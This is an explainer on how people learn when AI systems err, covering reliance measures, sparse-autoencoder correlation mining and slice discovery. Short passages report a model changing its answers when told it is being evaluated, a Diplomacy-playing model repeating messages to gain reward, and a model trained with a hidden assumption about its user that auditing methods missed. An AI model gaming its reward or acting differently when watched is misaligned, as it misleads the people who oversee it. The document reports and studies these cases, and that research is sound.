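# Showing people the hidden correlations, uncertainties, alternatives and sensitivities in AI outputs

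## What a person needs to know about an AI system, and how that knowledge is tested

An AI system usually gives its user one answer, such as a diagnosis, a price, a route or a paragraph of text. Researchers in human-computer interaction and explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users) compute facts about the system or its outputs that this answer leaves out. They present these facts as charts, sets, lists or written summaries, and run experiments to test whether people then understand the system better.

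A single answer from an AI system leaves out four things. Suppose a hospital system predicts whether patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge, and it returns "yes" for one patient. The doctor cannot tell which features tend to occur together in the system's outputs. For example, it might flag nearly everyone from one clinic, a correlation that nobody set out to look for. The doctor also cannot tell whether this patient belongs to a group on which the system is unreliable. Another answer may have been almost as good, since a second model with the same overall accuracy might return "no". The answer may also be sensitive, meaning that a small change in an input, such as a blood pressure reading a few points lower, would reverse it.

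### Mental models and error boundaries

A person's mental model of a system, a term from cognitive psychology, is their set of beliefs about how the system behaves, including when it is right and when it is wrong. It need not describe how the system works internally; according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), it should capture whatever behaviour is of interest. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) separates functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which also cover how it works. The most useful definition for deciding when to believe an answer comes from *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which describes a mental model as an understanding of the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors.

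The term "error boundary" comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which defines it formally. For an input x, a model h returns an output h(x). The error boundary is a function f that assigns "true" to the inputs where h(x) is correct and "false" to the rest. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different outputs. In the hospital, a doctor could know well which patients get a "yes" and which get a "no" (the decision boundary) but have no idea which of those answers are correct (the error boundary), or the reverse.

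In its simplest form, the doctor's mental model is then a second function that also assigns "true" or "false", but based on the features the doctor can see, which may differ from the system's. For example, the doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the records omit, while the system may use laboratory trends that the doctor has not read.

A person's mental model of when an AI makes mistakes can be too broad or too narrow. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which an AI called Marvin makes mistakes on small circles. Players who distrust Marvin on every small shape have over-generalised, and will reject correct advice about small squares. If they distrust it only on small red circles, they have over-fitted, and will accept wrong advice about small blue ones.

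### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of all cases but on only 50% of the cases in one particular tenth. It must then be right on about 94.4% of the rest, since 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 90%. A person working alone is right on 80% of cases in both groups. The person sees the AI's answer and may replace it with their own.

| What the person does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 80% |
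| Always follows the AI | 90% |
| Overrides the AI in its weak tenth | 93% |
| Overrides the AI in a tenth picked at random | 89% |
| Overrides the AI in a tenth where it is strong | about 88.6% |

Overriding the AI in the weak tenth of cases raises accuracy there from 50% to 80%, which adds three points to overall accuracy. Overriding it in a strong tenth lowers accuracy there from 94.4% to 80%, which subtracts about 1.4 points overall. Someone who acts on a false theory of the AI's errors therefore does worse than they would with no theory. The effect of a half-true theory falls in between, and with these numbers, overriding raises overall accuracy once about a third of the overridden cases belong to the weak tenth.

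### What studies measure

Experimenters disagree about what counts as evidence that a person has this kind of knowledge. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers and called for common frameworks. Five measures account for most of the testing in such studies.

One test is to have people predict the system's output on a new or altered input. Their accuracy is called the system's simulatability. The test is easy to run because it requires only the system, not the right answers, but a person could predict every output and still not know which ones are wrong. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* therefore distinguishes predicting an AI's output from detecting its errors or making good decisions with it.

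A more demanding test asks participants to state a correct hypothesis about the system's errors, such as "it fails on photographs taken in snow", which researchers can then check against its actual failures. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes such articulation questions from prediction questions and from fact questions, which test whether people remember terms. It also gives a reason to be wary of multiple-choice questions, which people can answer by guessing or by recognising an answer they could not have produced. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) tests people's understanding of the model with five-option questions, on which blind guessing would score 20% on average, and separately scores whether they can identify the regions where the model is weak.

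Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance from trust. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record case by case, while trust is an attitude, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. Out of 729 search results, they found only 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and those papers did not agree on a metric. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the rate at which people accept advice as the typical measure in older research on human advice. That rate is not enough by itself, because it doesn't show whether the accepted advice was right. The person in the worked example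 who always follows the AI accepts all of its advice, including the one in ten pieces that are wrong.

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct once the person has seen the AI's answer. It is the measure closest to what a patient or an employer cares about, but it is the least informative about what the person knows. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without knowing which cases the AI gets wrong.

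Finally, researchers can ask people whether they understand the system, and people sometimes recognise that they don't. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), volunteers used an AI assistant to help them judge from videos whether blood vessels had stalled. Asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% disagreed or were unsure. Their doubt was justified, since 62% of the users thought the assistant erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels, whichever version they had, even though the researchers had tuned different versions to favour different kinds of error.

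### How the measures come apart

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI came with one of two explanations: four example plates that it treated as similar, or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, which is a test of simulatability. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation.

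In a second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was correct, the displays again made no clear difference (78% correct answers with examples, 81% with ingredients). When it was wrong, people who saw the example plates still got 63% right, against 48% for people who saw the ingredient lists. For example, a participant who saw churros with chocolate next to four pictures of sweet potato fries could see what had gone wrong. Yet 65% of those who compared the two said they trusted the ingredient-list AI more, and 63% preferred it, so a designer who relied on preference would have chosen the display that left people worse at catching errors. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ between the two.

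Trust and preference are loose measures of understanding, and in one study, asking people whether they felt able to predict a system was also a poor measure of whether they could. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduced a six-item questionnaire about this feeling and gave it to 200 people who had just predicted how a program would classify the mood of short sentences. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well they had predicted. People felt more able to predict the program when word importance was shown as a heatmap instead of a bar chart, but they predicted no better. When randomness was added to the program, they predicted worse but felt just as able to predict it. However, in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other ratings, people who felt more able to predict did predict somewhat better, while people with more trust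 predicted worse.

Objective knowledge of an AI system can also fail to improve people's decisions. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant after watching either a video on how to use it or a longer one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted a grammatical or spelling error in two of every five suggestions. People who saw the longer video scored better on questions about the mechanism, but their finished letters needed more corrections, and they accepted more flawed suggestions per word. This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, fewer people in the longer-video group were native English speakers (42% against 67%), and an eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite. A plausible explanation is that learning how the assistant produces suggestions didn't tell people which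 ones contained errors.

### What an ideal user could have achieved

Even decision accuracy, the most practical of the measures, means little without knowing how accurate the AI was. In the food experiment, people who saw explanations answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendations and 46% for people with no AI. But the simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every recommendation without checking it would have done about as well as the people who saw explanations.

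*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two reference points. The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal user who sees the same information as the participants, knows how that information relates to the truth, and picks the better answer in each case. In the worked example, the baseline is 90%, and the benchmark is 93% for a display that marks the weak tenth. If people using that display score 91%, they have achieved a third of the possible gain over the baseline. If the benchmark were 99%, the same score would be only a ninth of the possible gain, and it would make sense to improve the display or the training.

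The benchmark also shows a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is applied to each case in hindsight. The ideal user in the worked example accepts wrong advice on 5% of all cases, because half of the AI's errors lie outside the weak tenth and nothing in the display identifies them. That counts as over-reliance under the usual definition, although no one could have done better. Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and the appropriate level as the ideal user's reliance level.

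The shortfall from the benchmark has two parts. If R is the benchmark, B is the score people actually achieved, and Rm is the best score possible at their own level of reliance, then the shortfall R − B is the sum of R − Rm and Rm − B. R − Rm is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. Rm − B, called discrimination loss, is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. The person who scores 88.6% by overriding the AI in one of the tenths where it is strong has mostly discrimination loss, because they override as many cases as the ideal user does, but the wrong ones.

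When Guo and colleagues applied this to published experiments, some conclusions changed. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so hardly any display could have made the pair better than the AI alone. In a study of law-school admission questions, Bansal and others had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. People did over-rely, but this caused little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, which lowering their general trust in the AI would not have fixed. The benchmark in such studies is an estimate, because every review or question is unique and nobody can observe how often the AI is right on exactly that one. Guo and colleagues used an upper estimate and checked their conclusions against a lower one, obtained by grouping similar cases.

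An experiment can show that people decided badly only if they had enough information to decide well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that participants often lack this information. It describes an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants are told that the AI is right on 80% of flights, and they see its confidence in each prediction. They are not told how common delays are, or what exactly the confidence figure is conditional on. The researchers find that explanations make people follow wrong advice more often, and they report over-reliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the best choice from this information, so the study has no standard by which to call the participants' decisions flawed.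 The paper also reviews 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

Hullman and colleagues' remedy is to tell participants which outcomes are possible, which actions they can take, how they will be scored, and enough about how the display relates to the outcomes to interpret it. The score should also reflect what people could know when they chose. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain was forecast has not made an error if the day stays dry. Researchers can then ask whether a loss arose from what people believed beforehand, how they read the display, how they revised their beliefs, or which action they picked. A better display could plausibly correct a misreading, but it may not help someone who reads it correctly and then chooses badly. Doctors and travellers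 rarely have a scoring rule in front of them, but Hullman and colleagues ask for one only in controlled studies that judge how well people decide, where the demand seems hard to refuse.

The same reasoning can put a value on a display before anyone has built it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the complementary value of a piece of information as the ideal user's score with it, minus the ideal user's score with only what existing decisions already contain. To someone who has the AI's answer and their own, a marker on the weak tenth is worth three points. A marker on a random tenth is worth nothing, because an ideal user would ignore it. (A real user might not, and would end up at 89%.)

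Guo and colleagues tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret, while the other used only features that people could interpret. By the researchers' measure, the AI with the disguised features offered more than twice as much complementary information, but it reduced people's average error only slightly more, by 6.24 percentage points against 5.96. Adding a standard display of each feature's contribution to the price gave a reduction of 5.88 points, no better than giving no explanation. When the display also highlighted the features that let this AI add to human judgment, the reduction was 6.94 points. The researchers designed the task to include complementary information, so the result is a proof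 of concept and does not show how much people would gain in a clinic or a bank.

The paper also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the information value available in the task, and unaided human judgments carried about 15%. Judgments made after seeing the AI's prediction carried about 30%, less than half of what people would have achieved by copying it. The analysis also identified cues that people were neglecting. For instance, a flickering face in the video would have added more information to the human judgments than to the AI's predictions, so it is a good candidate to point out to people.

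## Finding hidden correlations in large collections of AI outputs

The link between one clinic and a "yes" from the hospital system is a hidden correlation, meaning that two features occur together more often than they would by chance and nobody had looked for the link. A computer can search a table of patient records for such links by comparing every pair of columns. A collection of chatbot answers has no columns, so someone has to think of the features to check and mark every answer for them. For example, someone would have to mark each answer's language and emojis before anyone could check whether answers in French contain more emojis than answers in English.

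Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) automate the marking in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their software marks each text for tens of thousands of features at once, then scores pairs of features by how often they occur together.

### How a sparse autoencoder turns text into labelled features

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers carry a lot of information about meaning, but each one usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret it on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the list into a much longer one, in which only a few entries are above zero at any time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this design relies on the fact that a large body of text covers very many concepts while a single sentence contains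 only a few.

If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes a list of features a = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of the original list, x̂ = W₂a + b₂. In one common version, training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term measures how much the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the feature values, which penalises using many features at once. Many of the learned features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, even though nobody gives the network a list of concepts to look for.

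Jiang and colleagues use such a network in four steps:

1. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and the autoencoder converts its activations on every token into 65,536 features.
2. Most features have a label in words. To write one, a language model compares ten phrases that activate the feature with ten that do not and describes the difference, for example "mentions of dogs".
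3. For each feature, the software keeps the highest value that any token in the document reached. This gives one vector per document, whatever the document's length.
4. The software reduces each entry of the vector to a yes or no (is the feature present?) and counts how many documents contain both features of a pair.

Because step 3 keeps only the maximum, a recipe that mentions a dog once can count as a document about dogs. The reader model doesn't have to be the model that wrote the documents, so an outside researcher can study the answers of a company's chatbot without access to the chatbot's internal workings.

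### Scoring the pairs

Raw counts would mostly turn up pairs of common features. Jiang and colleagues therefore use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two features occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If P(i) is the share of documents containing feature i, and P(i, j) is the share containing both i and j, then

NPMI(i, j) = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

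The score is 0 when the features are unrelated, 1 when each occurs only with the other, and −1 when they never meet.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and 20 contain emojis, including all 10 Croatian texts. If the two features were unrelated, we would expect only 0.2 texts to have both (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02), so the overlap is 50 times larger than expected. The score is log(50) / −log(0.01) = 3.91 / 4.61, or about 0.85. If 500 texts contained emojis, again including all 10 Croatian texts, the overlap would be only twice as large as expected, and the score would drop to 0.15.

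A simpler measure, the share of Croatian texts that contain emojis, would be 100% in both cases. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure of this kind, which is easier to interpret and shows the direction of a link ("most texts about X are offensive"). They mainly used NPMI because the simpler measure does not account for how common each feature is. But if two features each occur in only one text, and it is the same text, their NPMI is a perfect 1, so a search over this many pairs needs a correction for such coincidences.

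Most high-scoring pairs are obvious. For example, texts with a "dog" feature tend to have a "pet" feature. A second filter therefore uses a standard model to convert the two labels into vectors and measure how close they are in meaning. It keeps only pairs with a high NPMI and a low similarity, for instance an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also drop features about grammar or formatting, and pairs whose features mostly activate on the same word, since these are often one concept under two labels.

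### Tests with planted and natural correlations

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with a known correlation among 990 texts from the Pile, a large public collection used to train language models. Some planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and some gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. Pairs matching the planted correlations were among those that passed both filters. A language model given the same texts and asked directly for correlations found them only some of the time, and shuffling the texts changed its answer.

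The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which they gave to the language model in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found each planted correlation.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
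| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder. The researchers knew what they had planted and used keywords to pick out the relevant pairs, counting a label that mentioned "Russian" or "Slavic" as a match for Croatian. Someone who did not know the answer would have had to notice that pair among the others and read the texts behind it. For most of their work, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap language model from 2025, and a current model would probably miss less.

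Real texts have no list of right answers, so Jiang and colleagues checked the pairs differently. They ran the search separately on 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. Then they wrote new labels for the features in the pairs it found, had a language model judge which texts contained each feature, and recalculated the NPMI from those judgments. The recalculated scores were generally higher than for pairs proposed by a language model or found by a topic model (an older technique that groups words that tend to appear together).

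In the comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biography features occurred with features for category labels. Reading the texts explained both Pile correlations. The software questions and answers came from StackExchange, a set of forums where programmers answer each other's questions, and the biographies came from Wikipedia, which lists categories at the bottom of its articles.

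The language model's own proposals varied in quality. For the comments, it suggested that those criticizing media bias also tend to discuss Russian interference in elections, but none of the comments checked did both. Many of its proposals for the Pile were true but obvious, such as that clinical studies contain medical terminology. But it also found the link between programming and question-and-answer format, so the autoencoder was not needed for one of its two highlighted results on the Pile.

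### Comparing two sets of outputs

The same yes-or-no marks can show how one set of texts differs from others. For each feature, the software takes the share of documents containing it in the target set and subtracts the highest share in any other set. A language model then rewrites the labels of the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model checks each hypothesis against every response.

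Jiang and colleagues used this to compare the answers of Grok-4, a chatbot model from xAI, with those of nine other leading models on 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 ended its answers with an offer of further help more often than the others (46 percentage points above the next highest), and it more often asked what the user had meant. In another comparison, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash "You are being evaluated" before giving it programming problems, and its answers more often began with a formal statement of the problem and a structured plan. Telling it that it was deployed in production had a similar effect, so the change isn't specific to prompts about evaluation.

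The main alternative is to have a language model read the answers side by side, list the differences, and then summarise or cluster the lists. On the Grok-4 comparison and two others like it, this used 25 to 28 million tokens, against 3.5 million for the autoencoder method. With only two sets to compare, the language model approach used about twice as many tokens as the autoencoder method. The autoencoder method saves more when there are many sets because the reader model processes each set once and the software can reuse the result in every comparison.

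It is less clear whether it also finds better differences. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the autoencoder's hypotheses described larger differences on average, but Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this measure mixes up how often a hypothesis applies with how accurately it identifies the right model. If a hypothesis applies to a fraction f of cases and identifies the right model in a fraction acc of those, its score is f × (2 × acc − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model therefore scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

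Kempf and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with an improved language-model method, scoring the two parts separately on new prompts. The methods scored about equally on both parts, and on how interesting other language models judged the hypotheses to be. They differed in how general their findings were. When one version of Gemini used more tables than another, the language-model method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters (the symbols that draw a table in plain text). Only the language-model method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

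These results conflict less than they seem to. Kempf and colleagues always compared two models. When Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of outputs, they also found the methods about equally good at producing hypotheses that held up, but the autoencoder did better when they compared one model with nine others.

Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a model deliberately trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, because both searched the model's answers to ordinary prompts, where it hardly ever showed.

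### From a correlation to a cause

A list of correlations shows which features occur together but not why. For example, offensive language could occur with mentions of religion because commenters attack religious people, or because religious people complain about being attacked. The most complete example of how to get from a correlation to an explanation is Jiang and colleagues' case study of Tulu-3, an open language model whose developers trained it on a published set of prompts and model answers.

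They searched 10,000 of these training examples for correlations between features of the prompt and features of the answer. Mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt were unexpectedly correlated with a feature labelled "hope" in the answer. They read the examples and found the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answers. The language model they had asked directly for correlations in the same data had not found this correlation.

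At this point they knew only that the phrase was in the training data. To test whether Tulu-3 had learned it, and what triggered it, they generated new problems that varied one property at a time (mathematics or programming, one part or several, with or without a character). Tulu-3 produced the phrase when a problem had several parts and a character, to some extent even when the problem was about programming. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never produced it. Because the researchers had changed the prompts themselves, this is evidence that the format causes Tulu-3 to produce the phrase. The phrase was in the training data because the people who built the training set had asked for it in their instructions to the model that wrote the answers.

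Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a correlation whose cause is less certain. They studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Training gave a small reward for every message to another player, and the model started sending duplicate messages. As these increased, so did duplicate entries in the model's private diary, which earned no reward. Counts of the repeated text confirmed both increases. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to repeat itself for the reward and carried the habit over to the diary. This is plausible, but they saw the pattern in only one successful training run and did not test the explanation, for example by removing the message reward.

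### Wrong labels, missing features and too many pairs

The labels are the weakest part of the method, because they are all a person sees at first and they can mislead. In one search, Jiang and colleagues looked for links between prompts and answers that had grown stronger over five generations of OpenAI models. One link was between role-play prompts and a feature labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". When they relabelled the feature using examples from the answers, it turned out to be about describing objects as if they were alive. They then wrote 185 role-play prompts to check this and found that newer models do it more, with GPT-5 doing it almost every time.

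A feature can also fail to activate on texts that contain its concept, or the autoencoder may have no feature for the concept. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted-text test with a smaller autoencoder of about 16,000 features, they recovered none of the correlations, probably because it often lacked the necessary features (no label mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages). Even the large autoencoder had about 4,000 features without a label. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because Goodfire, the company that trained it, had removed many features related to harmful content, which would make harmful behaviour harder to find.

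Another difficulty is the number of pairs, which is about 1.9 billion for 61,521 labelled features. The filters remove nearly all of them, but a person still has to read the rest and decide which ones matter. The search through the OpenAI models ended with about 70 pairs, and the researchers chose the one about role-play "largely out of interest". That is a reasonable way to find an example for a paper, but it would be a poor way to audit a medical chatbot, because the important pair might be one of the others.

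### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Many researchers have become sceptical of sparse autoencoders in general, and Peng and colleagues review the evidence. Kantamneni and others tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did no better than those built directly on the model's activations. Wu and others found that asking a language model to include a concept in its answer works better than turning up the matching feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

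Peng and colleagues accept these findings but argue that they come from a different kind of task, in which the researcher names the concept in advance. The autoencoder only approximates the original activations, so it has less information than a method that uses them directly and predictably performs worse. When the researcher does not know which concept to look for, a list of tens of thousands of candidates is valuable even if the individual detectors are mediocre. Errors also matter less, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept without using the feature, as Jiang and colleagues did when they recalculated their scores.

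Research on images gives some support for this. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of an image model without labels. For 26% of the object categories in a standard set of photographs, at least one feature matched the category reasonably well, compared with 8% for principal component analysis, a classical method. Another version of the autoencoder reached about 40%, which still left most categories without a good feature. The researchers also ranked features by how well they separated butterfly subspecies that look alike, and features for markings that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart ranked near the top. They call this rediscovery and leave the discovery of anything new to future work.

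Two results challenge this argument. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network kept random values instead of learning. The random versions were only 3–8% worse when classifiers could use five features at a time. Peng and colleagues could discount this result because the test again used concepts named in advance, but it does cast doubt on how much of the features' apparent meaning comes from training. The results of Kempf and colleagues are harder to discount, because finding unexpected differences between models is a case of discovering unknowns, and a plain language model did this as well as autoencoders. The case for autoencoders looks strongest for the search over pairs, where one pass over the texts yields counts for every combination and a language model asked directly was erratic.

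### Whether people understand the model better

The evidence above concerns whether the correlations are real. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether seeing a list of co-occurring features helps people understand the model better. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing half of the participants the Tulu-3 finding and asking all of them to predict which new prompts will produce the phrase, which is a test of simulatability.

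*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that displays features of this kind to people who want to examine a program that sorts texts into categories. For each feature, SAEfarer shows snippets that activate the feature, a table of the program's right and wrong answers on texts with that feature, and a chart of how the predicted probabilities change as the feature gets stronger. Users can also type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature. The table is directly relevant to the error boundary because it could show, for example, that the program often misfiles news articles containing sports statistics.

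The closest thing to a test of understanding is an experiment by Yan and colleagues, which is, as far as they know, the first to measure whether such features help people with a practical task. It concerns links between a feature and a stage of training, not between two features. They showed 32 people pairs of short excerpts from the Diplomacy games and asked which came from later in training, with and without a hint, such as that the model increasingly poses as an emperor. Twelve of the hints came from groups of similar autoencoder features and six from a language model's summaries of the games.

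Without hints, people were right 48% of the time, which is what guessing would give. Seven of the twelve autoencoder hints raised accuracy, in the best case to 100%, and five lowered it. Of the six hints from summaries, one raised accuracy and five lowered it, in the worst case to zero. These figures are rough, since the 277 responses amount to at most about 15 per hint. The reported changes also all work out to be relative to the same 48% baseline, so they partly reflect how hard each hint's excerpts were.

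Some hints probably failed because the excerpts were too short to show the behaviour. Several of the pairs for the hint about foreign languages contained no foreign language. Three developers of the game environment had beforehand judged 90% of the summary-based hypotheses and 85% of those from grouped features to be helpful, so their ratings would not have predicted these failures. Language models were also a poor stand-in for people as judges, since 26 of the 29 grouped-feature hypotheses significantly improved the models' accuracy on the same kind of task.

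## Finding the kinds of case on which a model fails

A search for correlations can also include whether the model was right. If a car's camera system misses stop signs mainly in photographs taken in snow, then snow and errors are correlated, and the snow photographs are a slice (a group of cases that share a describable property) on which the system is weak. People can describe this part of the error boundary and act on it. The manufacturer could collect more photographs in snow or delay the launch in snowy regions, and drivers could learn not to rely on the system in snow.

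Images, like chatbot answers, have no columns to search, and the property that matters may not be recorded anywhere. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some had learned to identify chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, so they often failed on patients without a drain. A missed diagnosis could be most dangerous for these patients, but the records may not show who has a drain. Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups without a list of properties to check.

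### How the algorithms work

Eyuboglu and colleagues called their algorithm DOMINO. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced another, PLANESPOT. Both follow the same steps:

1. **Embed the cases.** The software converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. It uses images that the model did not see in training, because models make few mistakes on their training data.
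2. **Cluster them, taking the errors into account.** The software groups images that look alike and on which the model behaved alike.
3. **Show the top examples.** For each of the worst groups, a person sees the images that are most typical of it.
4. **Name what they share.** A person or a language model describes the group in words, such as "stop signs in snow".

DOMINO takes its embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions. It then assumes that every image belongs to one of several slices, and adjusts the slices until they make the data as probable as possible. An image with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ contributes the logarithm of

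Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(z | Sⱼ) × P(y | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷ | Sⱼ)^γ

where P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in slice j, and the other terms measure how typical the embedding, the label and the prediction are of that slice. The constant γ sets how much the model's behaviour counts. If γ is 0, only appearance matters. If γ is large, the stop signs that the model missed and the ones it detected end up in different slices, even if they look alike. DOMINO returns the slices where predictions and labels differ most.

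PLANESPOT uses the internal activations of the model under study instead of CLIP and reduces them to two numbers per image. It adds the model's confidence in the right answer as a third number and clusters the images on all three. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. For example, a cluster of 20 images with 10 errors scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, while a cluster of 200 images with 40 errors scores 0.2 × 40 = 8 and ranks higher.

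DOMINO can also name its slices automatically, because CLIP gives texts and images embeddings that can be compared with each other. It averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the most common class, which removes what, say, all birds have in common. Then it searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the remainder.

### Tests against known weak spots

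Both teams tested their algorithms on models with known weak spots. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, the model did badly on a known slice because the slice was rare, because the model relied on a misleading correlation, or because many of the slice's labels were wrong. DOMINO found the slice in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, the name it ranked first was correct for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice.

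Plumb and colleagues mislabelled some groups of training images so that their models would fail on them. With artificial images of simple shapes, the algorithm PLANESPOT found 88% of these weak spots and another, DOMINO, found 64%. With real photographs the figures fell to 48% and 38%, although the researchers had relaxed the criteria for success. The algorithms did worse when a model had several weak spots or when a weak spot was narrowly defined ("elephants with people" instead of "zebras"). Many failures occurred because an algorithm merged two or more weak spots into one group of images.

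### Whether people draw the right conclusion

An algorithm can find the right images and still leave the viewer with the wrong idea. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran what they believe is the first study of whether these algorithms help people form correct hypotheses about a model's errors. They define correctness with a performance gap. If D is the set of all images of an object, and Φ is the set of images in D that match a person's description, then the gap for a model f is

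Gap(f, Φ) = (accuracy of f on D) − (accuracy of f on Φ)

A hypothesis that a model fails on some kind of case counts as correct if the model's success rate on those cases is more than a chosen threshold, here 20 percentage points, below its rate on all cases. If a model detects 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points, so the hypothesis "it fails on stop signs in snow" counts as correct.

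The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study used five types of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each type, the researchers produced four slices with DOMINO, four with PLANESPOT and four by picking errors at random, which imitates an engineer who simply looks through the model's mistakes. Each participant saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 images, with the errors outlined in red, and described one group of images on which they thought the model did badly. They also marked which of the 20 images fitted their description and rated how hard the description was to write.

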